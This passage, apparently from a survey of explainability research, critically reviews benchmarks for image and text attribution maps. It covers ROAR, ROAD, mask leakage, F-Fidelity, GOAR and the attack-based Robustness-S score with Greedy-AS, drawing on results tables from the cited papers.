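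*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce mask leakage, which occurs when the shape of the removed region carries information about the class that the remaining pixels do not contain. Leakage can also make a map that explains nothing look good. Suppose a map leads the test to hide the top of the picture for one class and the bottom for the other. In Keep and Retrain, where high accuracy is better, a new network can tell the classes apart by the position of the hole, so the map gets a perfect score.

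### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues analysed the problem with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H(C)=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit. If seeing the image $x$ reduces the uncertainty about the class $C$ to $H(C|x)$, the mutual information is

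$$I(x;C)=H(C)-H(C|x)$$

When two classes are equally likely, an image provides 1 bit of information about the class if it determines the class and 0 bits if it is unrelated to the class.

The mutual information between images and their classes sets upper and lower limits on the accuracy of the best possible classifier. With two equally likely classes, half a bit of information puts that accuracy between 75% and about 89%. ROAR's score is the accuracy of a retrained network, so Rong and colleagues could study the information left in the altered images as a stand-in for that accuracy.

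Let $M$ be the mask, which marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image, with the gaps filled in. The information that determines the outcome of the test then splits into three parts:

$$I(x';C)=\underbrace{I(C;x'|M)}_{\text{feature information}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}}-\underbrace{I(C;M|x')}_{\text{mitigating term}}$$

Feature information is the part that the test should measure. It is the information about the class that the altered image adds once the mask is known. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigating term is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

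The mitigating term depends on how well the filling hides the mask. If the removed pixels have a colour that occurs nowhere else, the altered image reveals the mask, so being given the mask separately adds no information. The mitigating term is then zero, and all of the mask information counts towards the score.

In the left-or-right example, suppose both sides are equally likely and the background contains no clue. The mask alone determines the answer, so the mask information is 1 bit and the feature information is zero. If the hole is plainly visible, the mitigating term is zero and the total is 1 bit, so a retrained network can be right every time. If the filling hides the hole perfectly, knowing the mask would still add 1 bit, so the mitigating term is 1 bit and the total is 1 − 1 = 0. The network can then only guess, and the good map correctly gets a good score.

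### How much the masks reveal

To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues computed attribution maps for a ResNet-18 with 84.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. They then trained new networks on the masks alone, without the images' pixel values. Accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad.

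Networks retrained on the actual photographs did no better. Their accuracy was about 74 to 76% when the average colour replaced the top 10 to 70% of pixels, as ranked by the same maps. The masks alone could therefore account for most or all of the ROAR score.

This explanation works only if a network can identify the replaced pixels from the altered photograph. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to do this, and it made almost no mistakes when the pixels were replaced with the average colour. The mitigating term must therefore have been close to zero.

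Faithful maps could also produce the 80% figure. A mask that follows the outline of a horse is a silhouette, and many objects are recognisable from their silhouettes. The maps also explained a network that was usually right, so the masks may partly encode its answers. Both effects can occur with a good map, but ROAR would still penalise the map for them.

### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

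Rong and colleagues proposed Noisy Linear Imputation, which estimates each removed pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}}x+\frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x$$

The four direct neighbours (above, below, left and right) count twice as much as the four diagonal ones because they are closer. The eight weights add up to 1. The estimate is often good because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

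If all eight neighbours of a removed pixel are intact, the estimate is a weighted average of their values. If some neighbours are missing too, their estimates depend on each other, so the method sets up one equation for each removed pixel, inserts the known values and solves all the equations together. This is fast even for large gaps because each equation involves only nine pixels.

Suppose two pixels are missing side by side where a dark area with a value of 0.2 meets a light area with a value of 0.8. One missing pixel, $a$, belongs to the dark area and the other, $b$, to the light one. Inserting the known neighbours gives

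$$a=0.267+\frac{b}{6},\qquad b=0.567+\frac{a}{6}$$

The solution is about 0.37 for $a$ and 0.63 for $b$. The sharp edge becomes a gradual transition, and neither pixel's colour reveals that it was replaced.

The last step adds a little random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, every replaced pixel would exactly equal the weighted average of its neighbours, and a network could learn to detect that pattern.

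The network used to detect replaced pixels did much worse on this filling than on the average colour. A generative network that fills in the missing pixels hid the masks even better, but Rong and colleagues still preferred interpolation. The generative network took a lot of computation to train and tune, added false details such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing.

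### Agreement between the two removal orders

A good map should do well whether the test removes the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. When the test replaced the removed pixels with the average colour, Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad ranked last of the four Integrated Gradients variants in one order and first in the other. When it used interpolation instead, both orders gave the same ranking: SmoothGrad, plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad.

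Rong and colleagues then compared the rankings of all eight methods at each level of removal. The table shows the rank correlations for CIFAR-10 and for the larger photographs of Food-101, which they classified with a ResNet-50.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, average colour | CIFAR-10, interpolation | Food-101, average colour | Food-101, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
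| Most against least relevant first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained against not retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained against not retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, changing only the replacement value took the two removal orders from no agreement to fairly good agreement. The maps were the same in both columns, so their negative scores, which Cai and colleagues blamed for the conflict between ROAR and Keep and Retrain, can't be the whole explanation here.

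The Food-101 results are much weaker. Agreement between the orders improved with retraining but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without it. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and say that Food-101 supports their findings. They point out that the accuracy curves on this dataset are so close together that small differences can change the ranking. That may be true, but it also means that the test could hardly separate the methods.

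Agreement between the two orders is also only indirect evidence that a test is valid, since two tests with the same bias would agree too. The orders can disagree for a legitimate reason. Rong and colleagues note that a method could be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels, in which case the two orders should rank it differently.

### Skipping the retraining

The last two rows of the table show whether retraining is still necessary. With interpolation, the original network and the retrained networks gave almost the same ranking of attribution methods on both datasets. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and named the resulting method ROAD, short for "remove and debias".

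Evaluating one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD, 99% less. ROAD saves time by skipping the retraining, not by interpolating. Filling the gaps with the average colour, also without retraining, took only 18 seconds, but the resulting rankings were nearly unrelated to those from retrained networks.

The rankings agree with and without retraining, but the accuracies still differ. For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, interpolating the top-ranked half of the pixels left the original network with an accuracy of 45.63% and a retrained one with 67.52%. Retraining recovered 22 points, so the interpolated images still differed from those the original network was trained on. The gap was far larger when the average colour replaced the pixels, with an accuracy of 14.67% for the original network and 74.95% for a retrained one.

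ROAD does not retrain the network, so it also avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. But skipping retraining weakens ROAD's link to the theory behind it, because the analysis of mutual information concerns the best accuracy a classifier could reach after learning from the altered images. The original network never saw a mask during training, so it could not have learned which shapes go with which classes. In ROAD, interpolation probably helps mainly by keeping the images closer to ordinary photographs. The evidence for skipping retraining is the measured correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, all from variants of two attribution methods.

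Recent papers have adopted ROAD partly because it needs little computation. *H-Sets* (2026) chose it over deletion and insertion because of their artefacts, and over ROAR because ROAR needs more computation. It tested only one removal order, most relevant pixels first, on the grounds that the original paper had found the same results with the reverse order. The correlations of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on Food-101 don't support that assumption. Domeniconi and colleagues instead combine both orders in one score by taking the output when the least relevant pixels are removed first and subtracting the output when the most relevant are removed first.

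The two orders can agree much better than they did on Food-101. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) used ROAD to test nine attribution methods on satellite images of burned land, and both orders ranked all nine identically. Several neighbouring methods differed by less than the reported variability, so the perfect match may be partly due to chance. The paper says that ROAD reduces some artefacts of removal but does not eliminate every effect of distribution shift.

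Small differences in ROAD scores need the same caution. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used ROAD on ImageNet as a check against leakage. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, its method scored within about 0.001 to 0.003 of a rival on two of three classifiers, but the standard deviations between runs were up to 0.003. ROAD also hasn't settled the disagreements between benchmarks, since the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion still rank methods differently.

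### Fine-tuning on random masks

Researchers can also leave the mask visible and use a network that has never had the chance to learn from it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had already found leakage in explanation methods that train one network to select the important pixels and another to classify the selection. When the two networks train together, the first can encode the answer in its choice of pixels. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a classifier trained on randomly chosen parts of the input, so it has no chance to learn such a code.

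*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to an existing classifier. It fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images in which up to 10% of the pixels, chosen at random, are set to zero. These masks don't depend on any saliency map, so the copy can't learn to associate their shapes with classes, and one copy can be used for every attribution method.

The evaluation then limits removal to the range covered in the copy's training. It removes a random half of the $s$ highest-ranked pixels, but never more than 10% of the image. In an image of 1,000 pixels, it removes 50 of the top 100, but only 100 of the top 400. It repeats the random draw 50 times. The score $\text{FFid}^+$ is the copy's accuracy on intact images minus its average accuracy after removal, so higher is better. A second score, $\text{FFid}^-$, does the same for the pixels outside the top $s$, and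 lower is better.

Fine-tuning greatly improves a network's accuracy on images with missing pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, masking 10% of the pixels lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%. The accuracy of the fine-tuned copy fell only from 73.10% to 72.97%.

To check the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a saliency map and tested whether each benchmark ranked the versions from cleanest to noisiest. The table shows the rank correlation between the amount of noise and the score when important pixels are removed. A correlation of −1 means the benchmark ranked the maps correctly, and +1 means it ranked them in reverse. "Partial removal" means removing a random part of the selected pixels without fine-tuning.

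| Dataset and map | Full removal, original network | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

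F-Fidelity was best or tied for best in every row, but partial removal alone did equally well in three of them. Fine-tuning made a difference only for Grad-CAM and the related method LayerCAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity's ranking was still far from perfect. When the benchmarks kept the important pixels and removed the others, all four ranked the versions correctly.

ROAR nearly reversed the correct order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and possible problems with training. Leakage could have this effect because a clean Grad-CAM mask tends to follow the object's shape, and noise breaks up that shape, weakening the clue it provides. But leakage can't be the only cause, since full removal also ranked the noisier maps higher without retraining. This is probably because scattered holes disrupt a network more than one compact hole does.

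Noise also makes a map less smooth, so a benchmark that measured only smoothness would rank the noisy versions correctly. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can compare two different attribution methods. When Zheng and colleagues compared two methods on Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient, with an $\text{FFid}^+$ of 0.229 against 0.202 and an $\text{FFid}^-$ of 0.055 against 0.105. They had expected this result because Grad-CAM's maps are more focused, but they had no independent evidence that these maps were more faithful.

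$\text{FFid}^+$ can also help estimate how many pixels matter. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 pixels are important and that a map ranks them first. The score rises with $s$ until the benchmark reaches its limit of 100 removed pixels, at $s=200$. It stays level up to $s=250$, then falls because some of the 100 removed pixels are now unimportant. Zheng and colleagues proved a version of this result under idealised assumptions. They confirmed the pattern on coloured digits that filled 10 to 25% of the image, although the real curves bent gradually.

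Comparing two attribution methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. F-Fidelity's advantage grows with each additional method because it fine-tunes only once. ROAD saves much more time, but the experiments did not include it. The fine-tuned copy also differs slightly from the original network. More masking during fine-tuning made the copy more tolerant of missing pixels but lowered its agreement with the original network's predictions, so Zheng and colleagues chose 10% masking as a compromise.

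Random masks don't prevent every kind of leakage. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examined attribution methods that explain a given class, using the true label as that class. An evaluation model could then predict the label better from the selected features than from the complete input. The selection reveals the label because it keeps evidence for it and leaves out evidence against it. Zheng and colleagues' comparison between Grad-CAM and the plain gradient may have this problem, since they computed both maps for the true label.

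*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that someone can deliberately exploit the gap. For film reviews, it built explanations from words typical of the predicted label, using nothing else from the classifier. EVAL-X did not detect that these explanations encoded the label, even though its classifier was trained on randomly masked text.

### Shifting the image instead of removing pixels

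*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) argues against removing whole pixels. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One map scores these pixels 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. Accuracy falls only once both pixels are removed, so ROAR rates the two maps equally, although only the first reflects the sizes of the differences.

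GOAR subtracts the attribution map from the image a little at a time. It then adds noise and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn the result back into a realistic image. Finally, it retrains the classifier and counts the images that the classifier gets wrong at any stage. Without the diffusion step, all the attribution methods did worse than a random map, because the retrained classifier learned to recognise traces of the subtracted map. Leakage can therefore occur even when no pixel has been removed.

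On handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, GOAR separated the methods better than ROAR or a retrained version of ROAD. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best, but this may partly reflect the procedure. The gradient is the direction in which the class score changes fastest, so subtracting it is an efficient way to lower the score.

GOAR also has an advantage in an artificial test with 64 features. ROAR and ROAD could not distinguish good maps from noisy ones in this test, but all 64 features were equally informative, so no removal order was better than another. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable when the aim is only to rank them.

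### Blurring a map can improve its score

ROAD makes the removed region harder to see, but the saliency map still determines which pixels are removed. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues asked whether a map can score better without containing more information about the classifier. They started from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A program that blurs a saliency map uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier.

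Let $Z$ stand for the classifier and the attribution method, $A$ for the original map and $\tilde A$ for the processed one. For a given image $X$, the theorem states that

$$I(Z;\tilde A\,|\,X)\le I(Z;A\,|\,X)$$

If processing nevertheless improves the ROAR score, the improvement doesn't come from additional information about the classifier.

Song and colleagues proved by example that this can happen. Their example has only two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the class is $X_1$. $Z$ is 1 or 2, also with equal probability, and indicates which feature the model treats as important. The map is $(2,1)$ if $Z=1$ and $(1,2)$ if $Z=2$, so it determines $Z$.

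ROAR sets the higher-ranked feature to zero. If $Z=1$, it removes $X_1$, and the retrained classifier can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. If $Z=2$, it removes the useless $X_2$, and the retrained classifier is always right. The average accuracy is 75%.

If we replace the map with $(A_1+A_2,\ A_1+A_2-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, the result is always $(3,\ 3-\varepsilon)$, because the two original scores always add up to 3. This processed map contains no information about $Z$. ROAR now removes $X_1$ every time, and accuracy is always 50%. The processed map gets the better score because it always points to the feature that determines the class in the data, whichever features the model uses.

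The example is extreme, since a model that used only $X_2$ would be right half the time. But real classifiers can also ignore informative features, as the wolf classifier did with the animals themselves.

To look for the same effect in real images, Song and colleagues processed saliency maps in two simple ways. A Gaussian filter blurs the map, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Both turn scattered selections into more compact patches. They tested nine kinds of map, including controls, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. With 10, 30 or 50% of the pixels removed, this gave 81 comparisons for each filter and benchmark:

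| Benchmark | Max-pooling improved the score | Gaussian blur improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts are based on results averaged over five runs, and some of the differences were small. The 81 comparisons also share datasets and maps, so they are not independent. The effect was strongest on the bird photographs. Grad-CAM showed no clear effect on any dataset, probably because its maps are already so coarse that a small filter hardly changes them.

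The better scores of blurred maps might still be deserved, because a blurred map might contain less information about the classifier but rank the pixels better. If a map ranked every pixel in exactly the wrong order, reversing it would add no information but would make it correct. Similarly, blurring could remove noise from a map and bring out the right region.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty because it uses no saliency maps. Song and colleagues removed either randomly scattered pixels or a single randomly placed rectangle from the bird photographs, then retrained the network. The table shows the retrained network's accuracy in percent.

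| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neither selection contains information about the classifier, yet at 50% removal their results differ by almost 43 points. This fits Khakzar and colleagues' suggestion that grainy maps leave parts of a feature for the new network to learn from. An attribution method can therefore beat the usual random control by a wide margin just by drawing compact patches.

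Song and colleagues also measured the smoothness of the maps by their total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring scores and is low for smooth maps. For the unprocessed maps, a straight line relating total variation to ROAR accuracy had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for) between 0.82 and 0.95 for every combination of dataset and removal level. This correlation alone doesn't show that smoothness causes the better scores, since good methods might happen to produce smooth maps, but the blurring and rectangle experiments make a causal effect much more likely.

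It isn't surprising that ROAD has the same bias. Interpolation restores an isolated missing pixel well because its neighbours are still there, but can only fill the middle of a large hole with a blur. Hiding the mask therefore doesn't equalise how much information scattered and compact masks remove, and may increase the difference.

Smooth maps don't always score better on ROAR, however. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, noisy versions of Grad-CAM scored better than the smooth original. Two opposing effects may be involved. A compact mask removes more of the object, which lowers accuracy, but it can also reveal the object's outline, which raises accuracy. Which effect is stronger may depend on the images and the map, and a ROAR score doesn't separate them.

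Given these results, a better ROAR or ROAD score is not enough to show that a map contains more information about the classifier. The results don't show that the highest-ranked methods are unfaithful, or that the scores contain no information about faithfulness. Song and colleagues say they do not discourage the use of either benchmark, but they advise against ranking attribution methods by ROAR scores alone. They recommend also reporting the maps' total variation, so that readers can see how much of a method's lead might come from smoothness.

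## Finding the smallest attack confined to the selected pixels

When a test hides pixels, its result depends partly on what replaces them and on the shape of the hidden region. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) proposed a benchmark that alters pixels with an adversarial attack instead of hiding them. The attack may change only the pixels that a saliency map selects, or only the others, and the score is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The attack searches for the new values that work best, so nobody has to choose a replacement value.

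### Robustness-S and its two scores

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the classifier gives to image $x$, $S$ a set of pixels and $\delta$ the change to the image. Robustness-S is the size of the smallest change within $S$ that produces a different class:

$$\epsilon^*_S=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0\ \text{ for every } i \text{ outside } S$$

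The experiments use $p=2$, so the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Changing one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives a size of 0.5.

To score a map, Hsieh and colleagues take its highest-ranked pixels as the selected set $S_r$ and all other pixels as $\overline{S_r}$. Robustness-$S_r$ is the size of the smallest attack confined to the selected pixels. A lower value is better, because even small changes to important pixels are assumed to alter the answer. Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$ is the size of the smallest attack confined to the other pixels. A higher value is better, because changes there are assumed to have less influence while the important pixels stay fixed. The first score is meant to show whether the selected pixels are necessary for the answer, and the second whether they are sufficient.

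Both scores are computed with the top 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of the pixels selected, up to 45%, and the area under each curve summarises the result. As in deletion, every map selects the same number of pixels at each percentage.

### Estimating the smallest attack

Nobody can compute the exact minimum for a modern network in a reasonable time, but any successful attack gives an upper bound. If PGD finds a change of size 2 that works, the smallest is at most 2. Hsieh and colleagues run PGD for 100 steps within $S$ and search for the smallest size at which it still succeeds. If it succeeds at 2, the search might try 1, and if that fails, 1.5.

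Verification methods instead give a lower bound, a size below which no attack can succeed. Hsieh and colleagues decided against these methods because they were slow and often gave very loose bounds.

An upper bound can rank maps incorrectly if PGD gets closer to the true minimum on some sets of pixels than on others. Suppose the true minimum is 1.0 for one map's pixels and 1.2 for another's, but the smallest attacks PGD finds are 1.5 and 1.3. The second map then gets the lower, and therefore better, Robustness-$S_r$, although the first map's true minimum is lower.

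### A linear example

A small made-up classifier shows how much this task can differ from tests that remove pixels. It has three features and computes the score $x_1+4x_2+2x_3$. The input $(5, 0, 1)$ has a score of 7, and the classifier's answer changes when the score falls to 0.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Fall in score when set to zero | Smallest attack on this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
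| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |

The last column is 7 divided by the weight, because the attack must lower the score by 7. Setting features to zero ranks feature 1 as the most important and feature 2 as irrelevant. The attack reverses this ranking, with feature 2 the most important and feature 1 the least, even though both methods describe the same function correctly.

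*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes global attribution methods, which describe a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline, from local ones, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the input. In its example, a model predicts capital from two investments as $1.05x_1+10x_2$. The second investment has the higher return, but if somebody has put 1,000 euros into the first and 10 into the second, the first produces 1,050 euros of the total and the second only 100. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), by several of the researchers behind Robustness-S, recommends comparing local and global explanations separately because they capture different things, but the later benchmark ranks both kinds together.

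In the linear example, one clear advantage of the attack is that the smallest attacks don't depend on a replacement value. Changing the replacement value from 0 to 1 completely changes the contributions: replacing feature 1 now lowers the score by 4, replacing feature 2 raises it by 4, and replacing feature 3 has no effect.

Hsieh and colleagues argue that optimising their scores also roughly optimises a bound on insertion and deletion, because an attack is the worst case of any change. This holds only for removals smaller than the smallest attack. Setting feature 1 to zero changes it by 5, less than the 7 an attack needs, so it can't alter the answer. Replacing half of a photograph is a much larger change than a typical adversarial perturbation, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The link to deletion can fail entirely, since feature 2 is the easiest to attack but deleting it has no effect.

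### Results on digits, photographs and text

The experiments used a convolutional network with 99% accuracy on MNIST, a ResNet on ImageNet, and a network with 71% accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of texts in ten categories. Each result is an average over 100 examples. For the texts, the attack changes the lists of numbers that represent the words, so the altered input may not correspond to any real words.

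Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. The counterfactual method searches for a small change that alters the classifier's answer, then selects the features that were changed. Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time. SHAP estimates a feature's average effect over many combinations of hidden features, and Meaningful Perturbation looks for a region that changes the output when altered. Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues' own method, searches directly for the pixels that do best on their scores. In the table, "selected" means an attack on the selected features (lower is better) and "rest" means an attack on all the others (higher is better).

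| Ranking | MNIST, selected | MNIST, rest | ImageNet, selected | ImageNet, rest | Yahoo!, selected | Yahoo!, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 | 7.64 | 1.71 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 | 3.14 | 1.86 |
| Expected Gradients | 91.05 | 93.24 | 48.82 | 26.88 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
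| Counterfactual | 102.81 | 69.88 | 46.10 | 27.12 | 2.96 | 1.95 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 | 4.04 | 1.74 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 | 3.34 | 1.81 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 176.61 | 78.58 | 158.01 | 21.56 | – | – |
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 | 2.41 | 2.13 |

Greedy-AS has the best score in every column, but its lead over the plain gradient and the counterfactual method was not statistically significant when the selected pixels were attacked on ImageNet. Three methods did worse than a random order in that column, and all three work by altering parts of the input and observing the output.

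Hsieh and colleagues also computed deletion and insertion for the same methods, and replaced the removed pixels with random values:

| Ranking | MNIST, deletion | MNIST, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | ImageNet, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 312.07 | 51.71 | 314.82 | 31.73 |
| Plain gradient | 153.58 | 174.18 | 276.78 | 86.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 150.90 | 177.12 | 256.51 | 109.94 |
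| Expected Gradients | 113.21 | 228.64 | 244.88 | 150.81 |
| SHAP | 213.32 | 125.93 | 143.27 | 28.06 |
| Greedy-AS | 94.24 | 270.75 | 219.52 | 183.66 |

SHAP had by far the best deletion score on ImageNet, but the pixels it selected were slightly harder to attack than randomly chosen ones (60.02 against 56.11). Because SHAP's maps looked noisy, Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its deletion score comes from adversarial artefacts, which are pixels that are vulnerable to perturbation but meaningless to people.

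This explanation fits the paper's own results poorly. If SHAP had found pixels that are vulnerable to small perturbations, an attack on those pixels should have been easy. The pixels may be vulnerable only to large changes, such as deletion, which a minimal attack avoids. The paper doesn't report whether the difference from the random order is significant, but SHAP's large lead on deletion disappears in the attack.

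### Other replacement values

Hsieh and colleagues used a black baseline for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which doesn't match a deletion test with random values. They therefore repeated deletion and insertion with five fixed replacement values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). These are some of the deletion scores on MNIST, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Random values | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
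| Random order | 312.07 | 453.01 | 392.69 | 495.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 150.90 | 134.64 | 258.50 | 372.18 |
| SHAP | 213.32 | 66.36 | 271.11 | 647.68 |
| Counterfactual | 137.69 | 840.78 | 90.50 | 101.31 |
| Greedy-AS | 94.24 | 252.44 | 155.59 | 223.99 |

SHAP is the best of the nine rankings when the replacement is black but worse than random when it is white. The counterfactual method moves from last with black to first with grey or white. It probably selects parts of the black background where a white stroke would turn the digit into another one, so painting those pixels black changes nothing.

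The paper describes Greedy-AS as consistently among the top methods whatever the replacement value. Most of the results support this, but with black replacement on MNIST it ranked sixth of nine on deletion. On Yahoo! Answers, Greedy-AS had the best deletion score with random replacement (1.56 against 2.23 for SHAP), but SHAP scored much better than Greedy-AS with zeros (1.52 against 4.60). These reversals are good evidence that the choice of replacement value can decide the result of a deletion test. The attack avoids that choice, but the reversals don't establish that it measures faithfulness any better.

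### Greedy-AS and the user study

The plain greedy method starts with no pixels and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score. It was designed to select pixels that are easy to attack, but on ImageNet its selected pixels were harder to attack than random ones (58.45 against 56.11). A pixel may have hardly any effect alone but a large effect in combination with others, and the plain method does not test combinations.

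Greedy-AS, where AS stands for "aggregation score", does try them:

1. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the pixels not yet chosen.
2. Add each subset to the chosen pixels and estimate the smallest attack on the combined set.
3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the size of the attack from which pixels the subset contained.
4. Add the 5% of pixels whose weights show the largest expected improvement, and repeat.

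The weights in the first round estimate the Banzhaf value, which in game theory measures how much a player contributes to coalitions on average. Using the first round alone gave 47.07 on ImageNet, so most of the gain over the plain greedy method comes from considering combinations, and the later rounds add a little more. The steps above are for attacks on the selected pixels; for attacks on the rest, the method looks for pixels that make the attack harder when held fixed.

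Greedy-AS took 136 seconds to choose the top 20% of the pixels in one ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.024 seconds for a plain gradient. Its maps are also unstable. Hsieh and colleagues searched for small changes to MNIST images that would most alter each method's top 20% of pixels, and Greedy-AS lost 61% of its selection, more than any method except the random order. They suggest that a faithful map must change when the classifier's behaviour changes sharply between similar images. This is possible, but such changes are hard to distinguish from noise.

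On digits, the method marks empty areas as well as strokes. It marks the black pixels around a 7 that would turn it into a 4 or a 0 if they were white, much as LRP marked the gaps on the left of a 3. A targeted version explains why the digit is not in a particular other class. For a 7, it highlights the upper left when the alternative is a 9, and the lower right when the alternative is a 2, because a horizontal stroke there would complete the 2.

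The user study used only texts. Thirty people with a background in computer science marked the five to seven words in each text that they considered most relevant to its correct category. The words marked most often in each of the 30 texts served as the reference. Greedy-AS matched this reference best overall, with a mean average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for Expected Gradients, 0.71 for the plain gradient and 0.25 for a random order. For the single highest-ranked word, Expected Gradients (0.90) and a method for texts called Anchor (0.93) did better than Greedy-AS (0.83).

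Hsieh and colleagues treat this as extra evidence that Greedy-AS finds the features responsible for the prediction, provided that people can identify those features. That condition is doubtful because the participants explained the correct category, not the network's answer, and the network was wrong on 29% of the test texts. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that the study measures plausibility.

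### A method that wins its own test

Greedy-AS searches for the pixels that give the best Robustness-S scores, so ranking first on those scores is weak evidence that it is faithful. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they turned to deletion and insertion. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) repeat the objection in *Rethinking Robustness* and conclude that the score is biased as a way of comparing methods. The objection doesn't affect comparisons among methods designed without the score in mind, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

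The evidence from other scores is contradictory. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, tested Greedy-AS against their own method, EVA, and up to nine others. They too replaced removed pixels with random values:

| Method | MNIST, deletion | MNIST, insertion | MNIST, Robustness-$S_r$ | ImageNet, deletion | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, Robustness-$S_r$ |
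|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.071 | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.769 |
| RISE | 0.248 | 0.558 | 0.093 | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.818 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.612 |
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.758 |

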